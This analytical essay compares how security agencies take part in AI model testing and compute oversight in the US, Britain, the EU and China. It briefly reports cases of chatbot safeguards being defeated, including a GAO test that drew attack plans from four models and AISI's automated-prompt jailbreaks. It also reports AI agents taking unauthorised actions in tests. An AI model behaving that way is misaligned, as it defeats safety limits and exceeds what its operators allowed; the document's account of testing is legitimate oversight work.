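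The case for having the NSA test models' cyber capabilities is fairly strong. The agency employs people who break into computer systems, and they are well placed to judge whether a model can do it too. They can also read secret reports on which systems foreign hackers are attacking and design test tasks based on them. Because NSA staff already have security clearances and protected computers, which a civilian centre would need time to obtain, the agency could start testing sooner. This matters because new models appear every few months.

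These advantages apply much less to other risks. Knowing how to attack a network does not help in judging whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, but the process could weaken the government's work on other risks if testing for them loses money and attention.

Even for cyber tests, the NSA's expertise is a reason to involve it, but does not show that its director should make the final decision. Liu tries to separate the two by having the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI. The assessors would check the evaluations, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final say. She concedes that this would take extra time and money, but thinks this manageable because the centres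 already work under defence contracts. Those contracts are also the proposal's main weakness, because they make the centres financially dependent on the department to which the NSA belongs, even though the centres do not rely on AI developers for money. The centres would probably catch a faulty task, but might be slower to tell the department that the NSA should test fewer models.

The NSA also has an interest in the outcome. Under the framework, developers are asked to give the government access to any model that the NSA's director designates as covered, and the agency's deputy director wants access to "all the models". Even staff acting in good faith will find it easier to believe that a model is dangerous if they want to study it. The framework is voluntary, which limits the harm, but a company that sells to the government may hesitate to refuse.

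The NSA's work as an attacker creates a further conflict. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and that the two have a joint task force to put commercial AI models on their most secret networks. Charles Moore, a former deputy head of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential for both attack and defence.

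If a model being tested finds an unknown flaw in a router that American hospitals and a foreign army both use, a purely defensive agency would tell the manufacturer, while an agency that also spies might want to use the flaw first. The NSA's defenders can reply that it also protects sensitive government networks, so unrepaired flaws harm it too. The order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find flaws and get them repaired, but it does not require the NSA to pass on flaws it discovers while testing models. An explicit duty to do so would answer much of this objection.

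Supporters of giving the testing to a civilian agency emphasise openness. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued in the Associated Press article that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain such decisions in public. A civilian agency can share its findings with outside researchers, who may spot mistakes, and with customers choosing between models.

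The usual argument against publishing detailed results is that they would help attackers. GAO, Congress's auditor, demonstrated a partial solution in November. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and got plans for bombings or attacks on the electrical grid from four commercial models, each in less than 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the plans were workable. GAO published the findings but withheld the prompts, the instructions and the name of the model behind each plan. The public learned that the safeguards of all four models could fail, but not how to defeat them. A cyber agency could similarly publish its threshold in general terms and list the models above it, while keeping the tasks secret.

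Choosing trusted partners requires even less secrecy. The order lets companies and officials decide together who receives a covered model early, but it sets no criteria, even though early access could be a large commercial advantage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such powers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would reverse the current consultation roles for one decision, with no obvious harm to national security.

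CAISI's experience in 2026 weakens the argument that a civilian agency is independent. The White House removed one director within days, stopped publication and reportedly set up an informal reporting line, without moving the centre out of the Commerce Department. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Fulfilling that hope depends on protections that CAISI does not appear to have, such as a director the White House cannot dismiss at will and a legal duty to publish. Without them, a return to civilian control might change which agency is in charge but leave the secrecy in place.

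The companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and asked policymakers to increase its funding. It may value the centre's expertise, but it also has reason to prefer a familiar partner to a security agency that might delay its products. Sacks worried about delay whichever agency did the testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what purpose government testing served if the largest companies were also hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can restrict or dismiss evaluators it hires, as the Associated Press noted. It can also leave a voluntary government scheme, but doing so would be more politically damaging.

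The evidence supports a continuing role for the NSA in designing cyber tests and supplying intelligence. It gives much less support to the NSA director's final say, under which the agency sets the standard, applies it and benefits from the access that follows. The government had a similar dispute over computer security standards in the 1980s.

### What would remain after a revocation

A president could revoke Executive Order 14409 with a signature. The director's power of designation would end at once because it rests on no statute, and the process would pass most of the first test of reversal. But the June memorandum on data centres would still bring the NSA into contact with AI companies, and the order left the agency's existing legal powers intact. The NSA could go on testing models that it planned to buy for its own use. A president who wanted to stop it from judging other people's models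 might have to prohibit this explicitly.

The second test is whether the agency's staff have left. There may be no staff to withdraw, since no public evidence shows that NSA officers moved into CAISI. The testing went to the NSA, where the testers presumably work in their own offices. If the NSA's role were revoked, their managers could assign them to evaluate the same models for military networks. The staff would formally pass the test if they stopped working on the civilian process, but their skills would stay at the NSA, and CAISI would not gain them.

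The third test depends on how the agency gets access. ExecutiveGov mentions two technical options, a service hosted by the company and a copy of the model on a system the government controls. A company that hosts the model can close the government's account on the day the order ends. If the NSA runs a copy on a classified network, the company cannot reach it and would depend on the contract and the agency's word that it had deleted the copy. The agency would also keep its notes on how each model behaves and where its safeguards fail. These notes lose value as new models replace old ones. Personal contacts at the companies last longer, and a company that hopes to sell to the military has good reason to maintain them.

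The fourth test, whether CAISI could do the work alone, is the most doubtful. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, which show that it can test advanced models. But it may not have the classified benchmark, and a revocation would not by itself require the NSA to hand it over. CAISI would also need cleared staff and secure computers to use it. If CAISI had to build a new benchmark, it would have no scores for earlier models at the start, so it could not tell whether the next model was a small improvement or a sudden jump. The companies might let it retest their old models, but this would take time and compute that it lacks.

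Congress could change this more easily than a president could. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape the isolated environments in which developers run them (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto a law that made testing compulsory. More money for CAISI would be a smaller request because it would not regulate anyone. The centre could also use the money to hire and train people while the NSA still runs the classified tests, so that it could take over those tests if a later president revoked the order.

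## Britain, the European Union and China

Britain, the European Union and China have each divided this work differently from the United States. Britain gave model testing to a civilian institute that works closely with the intelligence agencies. The EU gave it to a civilian office and left national security to its member states. In China, a cyberspace regulator, the police and the main civilian intelligence service share oversight of computing, and the police run part of it themselves.

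### Britain's AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the department then responsible for science and technology. Peter Kyle, the department's minister, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that AISI would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department.

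The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a team that tries to trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers. When one chatbot refused to list the ingredients for anthrax, the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems.

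AISI has £360 million of government money and roughly 100 employees, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It is therefore much better placed than CAISI to test models without a security agency's help. But it has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they trained their models.

Kyle's letter names several security bodies that work with the institute. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helps assess whether models could assist with dangerous science. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, contributes cyber security expertise. A team studying criminal misuse works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The letter gives none of them a vote on what the institute tests or publishes, so their role is advisory.

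They also receive information. The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. When a member of Parliament asked how AISI learns about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, the minister responsible, Narayan, described its cooperation with developers but mentioned no duty to report (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also said that AISI shares its insights with government departments, but did not say which ones or on what terms.

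In 2025 Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont held the post for less than a year, until Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, replaced him in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont was returning to a previous position at GCHQ.

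It is unclear whether Beaumont was on secondment from GCHQ. His official biography, the UK government's *Interim Director*, describes his GCHQ job in the past tense, but his return suggests that he may have kept a right to go back. The post was not reserved for GCHQ, so a new appointment was enough to end the agency's presence there. Some of AISI's other recruits from the intelligence agencies may also be on loan. If so, they would have to leave, or give up any right to return to their agencies, before AISI could pass the test on staff.

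A prime minister can also move the whole institute to another department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, could do this without legislation because AISI has no statute of its own. For the same reason, a minister could tell AISI to stop sharing its findings with GCHQ and to send back any officers on loan, and a successor could restore the arrangement just as easily.

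Frequent changes could also damage the institute's ability to work alone. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. AISI already pays far less than AI companies. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget gave AISI another £120 million. This should help it recruit but will not match the multimillion-dollar packages that some of its staff have turned down.

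AISI's access to models depends on both the companies and the US government. The Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, which cut off much of AISI's information without any change in British law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October AISI had resumed its tests, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

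The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants Britain to create a regulator that can compel companies to hand over models for testing. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's argument that AISI has excellent technical skills but depends on voluntary cooperation. Pressure for such a law grew after AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 test runs in July. Kanishka Narayan, now minister for AI, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

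Compulsory testing would make AISI's links with GCHQ more important. A company that does not want an intelligence agency to learn about its unreleased model can currently decline to give the model to AISI. A law requiring testing would remove that choice, so it should also state what information AISI may pass on and to whom.

### British data centres and investment reviews

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place* compares their new status with that of energy, water, transport and telecoms. The designation is administrative and gives data centres priority for government support, including cyber security advice from the NCSC and physical security advice from the National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence agency MI5. It does not allow officers from either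 body to enter a data centre or demand its customer list.

Since October 2026 the government has offered owners a reason to share more. Its Data Centre Covenant promises "strategic" data centres help connecting to the electricity grid. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists five tests that a site must meet to qualify, and the security test includes sharing information with the government and the NCSC. A group of ministers, chaired by the minister for AI, will run the scheme, so the NCSC gains information but no decision-making power. Owners can refuse to share, but few will want to, because they could then wait until the 2030s for power.

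The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make some of this cooperation mandatory. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) said that the government would pass the bill, which covers data centres and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the version ministers introduced in November 2025, companies would send these reports to their regulator and to the NCSC. Regulations from 2018 already make GCHQ the national incident response team for other essential services. The agency therefore has a legal claim to information about attacks, while the regulator decides whether to punish the company.

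Ministers proposed further changes in October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, one amendment would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Another commitment would limit the sharing of information abroad to European partners and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, but would not restrict who receives it within Britain. Smith (2026) claims in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Narayan had described the planned amendments more modestly, as a way to report serious incidents and review them properly. If Smith's reading is right, it will matter a great deal whether the inspectors come from a civilian regulator or from GCHQ.

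Investment review has a firmer basis in statute. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a secretary of state block a deal or attach conditions to it. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does specified work in sectors including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. The minister then has 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in for a full assessment, which lasts another 30 working days and can run for 45 more. A difficult case can take 105 working days, or about five months, not counting pauses or agreed extensions.

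Civil servants in the Investment Security Unit prepare each case, with advice from the intelligence agencies and other departments. The Act gives none of these advisers a vote, whereas in the United States the Defense Department is a full member of CFIUS. In 2022 the business secretary ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory it had already bought. The Act requires ministers to keep such orders under review and lets them revoke any that become unnecessary, though revoking an order would not change the agencies' advisory role.

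The July 2026 reorganisation moved the unit from the Cabinet Office, where officials coordinate national security policy, to the new business department. The move does not show that the intelligence agencies lost any part in the unit's work. The table sets out the legal basis of each British role and what it would take to end it.

| Security role | Basis | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's help for AISI | Administrative agreement | An instruction from the minister |
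| NCSC and MI5 advice to data centres | Administrative designation, alongside the agencies' general statutory functions | An instruction to stop; removing the designation alone would leave the agencies free to advise |
| Sharing information under the Covenant | Government policy | A change to the Covenant's security test |
| GCHQ's receipt of incident reports | Regulations from 2018, which the bill would extend to data centres | New legislation |
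| Intelligence advice on investments | Administrative practice within a statutory review | An instruction from the minister; abolishing the review would take an Act |

### The EU's AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created it in January 2024, and the AI Act, adopted later that year, gave it the job of supervising general-purpose AI models. The office is civilian partly because the EU had no security agency to put in charge. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The EU's intelligence centre analyses information but depends heavily on what the national services choose to send it.

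The office has much stronger powers than AISI. A company whose model crosses the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering companies to withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, a civilian office therefore checks the security of the data centres used for the largest models, a task that the American memorandum of June 2026 assigns mainly to security agencies.

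The AI Act gives no security agency a standing role in this supervision, not even as an adviser, but it does not exclude agency staff. The outside experts who help the office must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone, but the Act does not explicitly require them to be independent of intelligence services. The Commission also borrows officials from national administrations, which continue to employ them. A national cyber agency could lend it a model tester, and the Commission could end the posting, without any new law.

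Article 2(3) of the Act separates the office from national security work. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the task, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A private contractor running a system only for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, but a company that also sells the system to hospitals must follow the rules for that use.

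Suppose a data centre in France runs one AI system exclusively for the defence ministry and another as a public chatbot, on the same kind of chips. The AI Office could ask the company about the model behind the chatbot. It could not use the AI Act to examine the ministry's system or find out how much of the site's computing power that system used. An outsider trying to estimate the site's total AI activity would have to leave out the military part.

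The exemption keeps the AI Office out of intelligence work, but a member state can still pass its own law requiring a data centre to give its customer records to the security service. EU courts provide some protection. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that a state ordering telecoms companies to hand over data could not escape EU privacy rules simply by citing national security. That ruling concerned rules for telecoms providers, so it may not protect every customer of a data centre.

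### How national security services take part in the EU

The EU controls chip exports through its 2021 regulation on goods with civilian and military uses. The regulation contains a common list of controlled products, but exporters apply for licences from their own country's authorities. Those authorities must consider national foreign and security policy and the risk that the buyer will divert the goods. The regulation does not mention security or intelligence services, so each government decides how its own contribute. In the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based, the civilian and military intelligence services have a joint unit that warns the foreign ministry about buyers who may be helping foreign weapons programmes.

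The Dutch services advise the government, which could end this role without EU approval. It would still have to judge whether a buyer was genuine, and the EU has no spy agency that could do this for it. A more realistic reform would let the services keep sending warnings but limit their access to exporters' files. The foreign ministry could then keep the intelligence it needs while passing the test on access to information.

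Investment screening also remains national. Under a 2019 EU regulation, a government that screens a foreign purchase must inform the other member states and the Commission. It must take any comments they make into account, but it makes the decision itself. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a replacement that would require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive technologies, but they did not transfer the final decision to the Commission.

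In Germany, the economy ministry reviews foreign investments with other ministries, including defence and interior, and needs the whole federal government's approval to ban one. In October 2022 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the government was likely to let a Chinese-owned company buy a chip factory from the German firm Elmos, although the domestic intelligence service had advised against it. The government blocked the sale two weeks later. The intelligence service had no vote, and the public cannot tell how much its advice contributed to the change of mind.

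An intelligence service can have a stronger role in cybersecurity certification than the Dutch services have in export licensing. Under a 2019 EU law, products can earn a certificate that all member states recognise. An EU agency drafts the certification schemes and the Commission adopts them, but national bodies do much of the work. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which certifies information technology products, is part of the country's intelligence service, so the service makes the final decision on the certificates the centre issues.

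These certificates could also affect AI oversight, because under the AI Act a high-risk AI system with a suitable EU cybersecurity certificate counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. If a future scheme covered AI systems, an intelligence service could in effect decide for a civilian regulator whether a system meets those requirements. Spain could move its certification centre to a civilian ministry by changing its own law, but the engineers would have to move too, or the ministry would have nobody to examine the products.

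### Graded protection and cybersecurity review in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet regulator. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that President Xi Jinping heads, so although it is civilian, it is not independent of the party leadership. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes the CAC responsible for overall coordination and leaves the police and other departments in charge of their own fields.

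China's police have their strongest role in the graded protection of information systems, a scheme that dates from a 1994 government regulation. Under measures issued in 2007, owners grade each system from one to five by how much harm would result if it were damaged. At level two, damage could seriously harm individuals or do some harm to public order; at level three, it could seriously harm public order or do some harm to national security. Owners must file every system at level two or above with the police. National standards that took effect in December 2019 extended the scheme's technical requirements to cloud computing.

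If a company opens an AI data centre for banks and city governments and grades its cloud platform at level three, it must give the police a diagram of the system, its security rules and a list of its security products. Under the 2007 measures, it must also have the platform tested every year, and the police inspect it at least once a year. At level four, both happen every six months. The police can order the company to fix any weakness they find. The police ministry thus has a leading role in the scheme, which is the highest of the five levels of involvement.

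A separate 2018 police regulation allows officers to inspect internet companies and names data centres specifically. Officers can enter the premises, question managers and copy relevant information. Local forces often publicise fines for companies that ignore their security duties, so the rules have some effect. But these notices do not show how many AI data centres the police have inspected or how long they keep the information they copy.

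The CAC has a larger role in cybersecurity review. The review applies to operators of critical infrastructure when they buy technology that could affect national security, and to certain companies that handle large amounts of data. The current rules, in force since February 2022, explicitly cover high-performance computers, servers and cloud services. The CAC hosts the review office, and the police and state security ministries are among the 12 other bodies that take part.

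The review office normally has 30 working days for its first assessment and can take 15 more in a complex case. The participating bodies then have 15 working days to respond. If they agree, the office tells the company the result; otherwise it begins a special review, which normally lasts up to 90 working days and ends with a decision for the party commission to approve. A disputed case can therefore take 150 working days, or about seven months, and the office can extend it further.

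An objection from the Ministry of State Security can send a case to the special review, so the ministry's role goes beyond required consultation. But it does not have a vote in the usual sense, because the rules do not let it outvote the CAC. The party commission makes the final decision, and it could reduce the ministry's influence in practice without publishing a new rule.

The 2021 investigation of Didi, a ride-hailing company, is a rare visible example of the agencies working together. Two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review. Two weeks later, officials from seven departments, including the police and state security ministries, moved into the company to carry it out. The CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 but withheld the details of the national security problems. Didi was able to register new users again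 in January 2023, but the agencies kept their role.

### Police posts and foreign AI chips

In August 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would set up "network security police offices" inside major websites and internet companies. Officers posted there would learn of suspected crimes sooner and help the companies with security. The announcement included no list of companies, no end date and no description of what information the officers could see without a formal request.

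Local police have since publicised the opening of some posts, but without a complete public register it is hard to tell how many still exist, whether officers work in them every day, or whether any are in AI data centres. The announcement shows what the ministry intended, but it does not prove that every large technology company has a police officer reading its customers' data.

The ministry set up the posts by announcement, so it could presumably close them with an internal instruction, and a company would notice that the staff had gone. But the Cybersecurity Law would still require network operators to give technical support to the police and state security bodies, and the 2018 regulation would still let officers return to inspect. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to support intelligence work. Closing the posts might therefore remove the staff without ending the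 authority or the access to information.

In July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security published a general warning about back doors in foreign chips, but it was the CAC that publicly demanded an answer from Nvidia. On 31 July it summoned the company to explain possible back doors in its H20 chips, citing proposals in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

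The restrictions that followed are harder to trace to an agency. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported guidance that barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres and required some unfinished ones to remove chips already installed. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the government did not publish either instruction.

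If these reports are accurate, officials imposed a major restriction on AI compute without using the published review procedure, and could lift it privately, one buyer at a time. An approved company would know it could buy the chips, but outsiders might mistake its purchase for a change in policy. Neither report shows whether the police or the intelligence service had to agree, so it is unknown how involved they are in chip purchases.

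### Who could order a withdrawal, and who could check it

In Britain, ministers could end GCHQ's work with AISI by instruction, while Parliament would have to change the laws on incident reporting. The Commons would struggle to check the result. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had no confirmation until September. The date the institute then proposed fell during a parliamentary recess. Establishing which files GCHQ has received would be harder for the committee than arranging a meeting.

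The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament is better placed, because it can examine GCHQ's classified work. Its remit over other parts of government depends on a memorandum agreed with the prime minister. The committee and the prime minister could use that memorandum to make clear that the committee may examine AISI's dealings with the intelligence agencies. This would let a trusted group of legislators examine both sides of those dealings without making the model tests public.

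No single authority could order security services out of compute oversight across the EU. The Commission could send back officials on loan to the AI Office, but each government controls its own intelligence services. Every member state would have to agree to end the treaty's protection for national security. The European Parliament can question the Commission about the AI Office, and the Court of Justice can rule on whether a national law is compatible with EU law, but neither can routinely inspect an intelligence service's files. National oversight bodies do that, and their powers vary widely, so a withdrawal might be verifiable in the Netherlands but not in another member state.

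China's leaders could order a withdrawal more quickly than the EU could. The party commission could tell the agencies to stop taking part in cybersecurity reviews, and the government could amend the 1994 regulation that puts the police in charge of graded protection. Changing the duties in the Cybersecurity Law would require the national legislature. But China has no independent court or parliamentary committee that could publicly confirm that the security ministries had complied. Companies would know whether they still had to send their files to the police, though many would hesitate to tell anyone. Foreign observers could check the published filing rules for changes, but they could not reliably learn whether the Ministry of State Security still received the files in some other way.

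## Why security roles tend to last

British ministers could end GCHQ's work with AISI by instruction, and an American president could end the NSA director's role in model testing with a signature. But they may not want to, and the reasons for leaving a security agency in place tend to grow stronger with time. US surveillance law is a useful test because Congress put end dates on two well-known powers and then repeatedly had to decide whether to let them expire.

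### How a temporary role becomes permanent

An agency that works in secret holds most of the evidence about whether its work is necessary. Suppose an intelligence service tests AI models for three years and reports no disasters. Legislators who cannot read the results cannot tell whether the models were harmless, the tests were poor or the service prevented something. They have to rely on the service's own account, and agencies rarely report that their work is unnecessary. The legislators therefore extend the role, and three years later they still cannot tell whether it is needed.

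The civilian body loses technical skill more slowly. It has little reason to hire chip engineers or hackers while a security agency does the technical work, and those it already employs will leave for places where they can use their training. When someone eventually proposes that the agency withdraw, its supporters can truthfully reply that nobody else can do the job. Supporters in the United States can already make this argument because CAISI has a small staff.

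The information a security agency holds also prolongs its role. The agency accumulates site plans, customer lists and test scores, and a civilian successor would need these records to compare new cases with old ones. If the successor has no copies, it must keep asking the agency for them.

Fear of blame discourages politicians from ending security roles. A minister loses almost nothing by keeping an unnecessary role, but if they end it, they will face accusations after the next incident, whether or not the role could have prevented it. If a serious incident has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one in a five-year term is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. A minister who ends a role therefore runs about a one-in-ten risk of political damage, even if ending it does no harm.

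The budget for a security role pays for buildings, staff and contractors. The staff and contractors then have a reason to defend the role, as do the legislators who represent them. The civilian body would need new money before it could take the work back, and any savings would appear later, in another department's budget.

Secrecy and fear of blame make leaders unwilling to end a role, and lost skills and missing files can make them unable to. A determined minister can overcome the unwillingness in a day, but replacing lost skills may take years of hiring. A role may also last because the threat does, so its long life does not by itself show that it has outlived its purpose.

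### Securitization, path dependence and the ratchet

Three theories explain this persistence differently. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and claims that it justifies breaking the normal rules. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the issue has undergone "securitization". They generally prefer the reverse, desecuritization, which returns the issue to ordinary political bargaining.

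The theory predicts that an agency will keep its special role as long as the audience accepts that there is an emergency. Withdrawal would then begin with leaders talking about AI compute as a risky industry that needs rules, like banking or aviation. Didier Bigo, a scholar of policing and borders, objects that the theory gives too much weight to dramatic speeches. He thinks much security work grows out of professional routines, such as sharing databases and sorting people by risk. The Defense Department's computer system for export licences fits Bigo's account better, since it would keep carrying applications even if politicians stopped mentioning an emergency.

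Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) describes how increasing returns reinforce a first decision. Each step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely, because the benefits of staying rise compared with those of switching. Pierson takes four causes of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur: high start-up costs, learning through practice, the advantage of doing what others do, and people's habit of preparing for the option they expect to win.

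He illustrates the idea with an urn containing one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Both colours are equally likely on the first draw, but after three reds in a row the urn holds four red balls and one black, so the chance of another red is 80 per cent. By the same logic, a security agency's role would be easiest to withdraw in the first years, before one agency has all the trained staff.

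Critics object that path dependence explains stability much better than change. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) collects cases of institutions that changed gradually but kept their outward form, as people added new rules to old ones or used an old body for a new purpose. The under secretary's reported veto over chip licences fits this pattern, because control shifted while the voting rules stayed the same.

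The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government expanded its authority in each great crisis of the twentieth century and gave up only part of it afterwards. Governments can also use a surviving power for a new purpose. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to restrict trade with wartime enemies.

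The ratchet theory predicts that government grows suddenly after a shock, then shrinks only part of the way back. Its main weakness is that nobody can observe how large the government would have become without the crisis, and governments have also grown in calm periods. Some emergency powers do disappear, such as most of the United States' wartime price controls, which it dropped in 1946. The theory gives no clear way to predict which powers will last.

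The theories differ most on what happens to a security role during a long period without a crisis. Securitization theory suggests that the role should weaken as the sense of emergency fades, path dependence suggests that it should become more entrenched, and Higgs's account suggests that it should stay roughly the same until the next crisis.

### Why the default matters

Suppose that three bodies, such as the House, the Senate and the president, must all agree to end a power, and that each independently has a 50 per cent chance of favouring this. (This ignores Congress's ability to override a veto.) The probability of repeal is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent. If the power instead has a sunset clause, and lapses unless all three renew it, the probability that it ends is 87.5 per cent. The bodies' opinions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens when they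 don't all agree. The Entity List's rule that removals need a unanimous vote similarly makes listings harder to end.

More generally, if each body favours ending the power with probability *p*, repeal succeeds with probability *p*³ and a sunset clause ends the power with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Chance that each body favours ending the power | Power ends if all three must repeal it | Power ends unless all three renew it |
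|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 99.2% |

The second row is the most relevant to security powers, which usually have more supporters than opponents. Even if each body is four times as likely to favor keeping the power as ending it, a sunset clause ends it almost half the time, while repeal almost never succeeds.

But in practice the two chambers and the president do not decide independently. The same attack frightens all three, the same officials brief them, and party leaders coordinate votes. If all three always decided together, the power would end half the time under either rule, and the default would not matter. As a middle case, suppose a single event settles all three decisions 60 per cent of the time, with either result equally likely, and they decide independently the rest of the time. Repeal then succeeds 35 per cent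 of the time, and a sunset clause ends the power 65 per cent of the time. The default still matters, but the gap between the two rules shrinks from 75 percentage points to 30.

The simple model also assumes that each body wants either to keep the power or to end it. But many legislators want to keep it on different terms, and they see a deadline mainly as a chance to bargain over those terms.

### Section 702

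Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the US government require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, so agencies did not need a separate order for each target. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies' databases also hold messages between those targets and Americans, and the main dispute in Congress is whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies should need a warrant to search for those messages.

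The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces the Section 702 power to surveillance that President George W. Bush started without court approval after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When the court later insisted on approving each target, Bush's officials complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August 2007 Congress passed a temporary law due to last 180 days. That law expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with Section 702, which lasted almost 18 years.

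Congress gave Section 702 an end date at the outset and a new one at every renewal. Apart from short extensions, it renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. If each renewal had needed the approval of three bodies, each deciding by coin toss, the chance of three renewals in a row would have been one in 512. If each body had favoured renewal 90 per cent of the time, still independently, the chance would have been about 39 per cent, which is much easier to believe.

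The renewals changed the law's powers as well as its expiry date. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade. It also extended the duty to assist to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a description that would fit many data centres. But the same law completely banned "abouts" collection, in which agencies gather messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from that target. The ratchet theory fits the first two changes but not the third.

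The next deadline was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. Early on 17 April, the House failed to pass both a five-year extension and the 18-month one, which about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that both chambers then approved an extension to 30 April without a recorded vote. A later law moved the deadline to 12 June.

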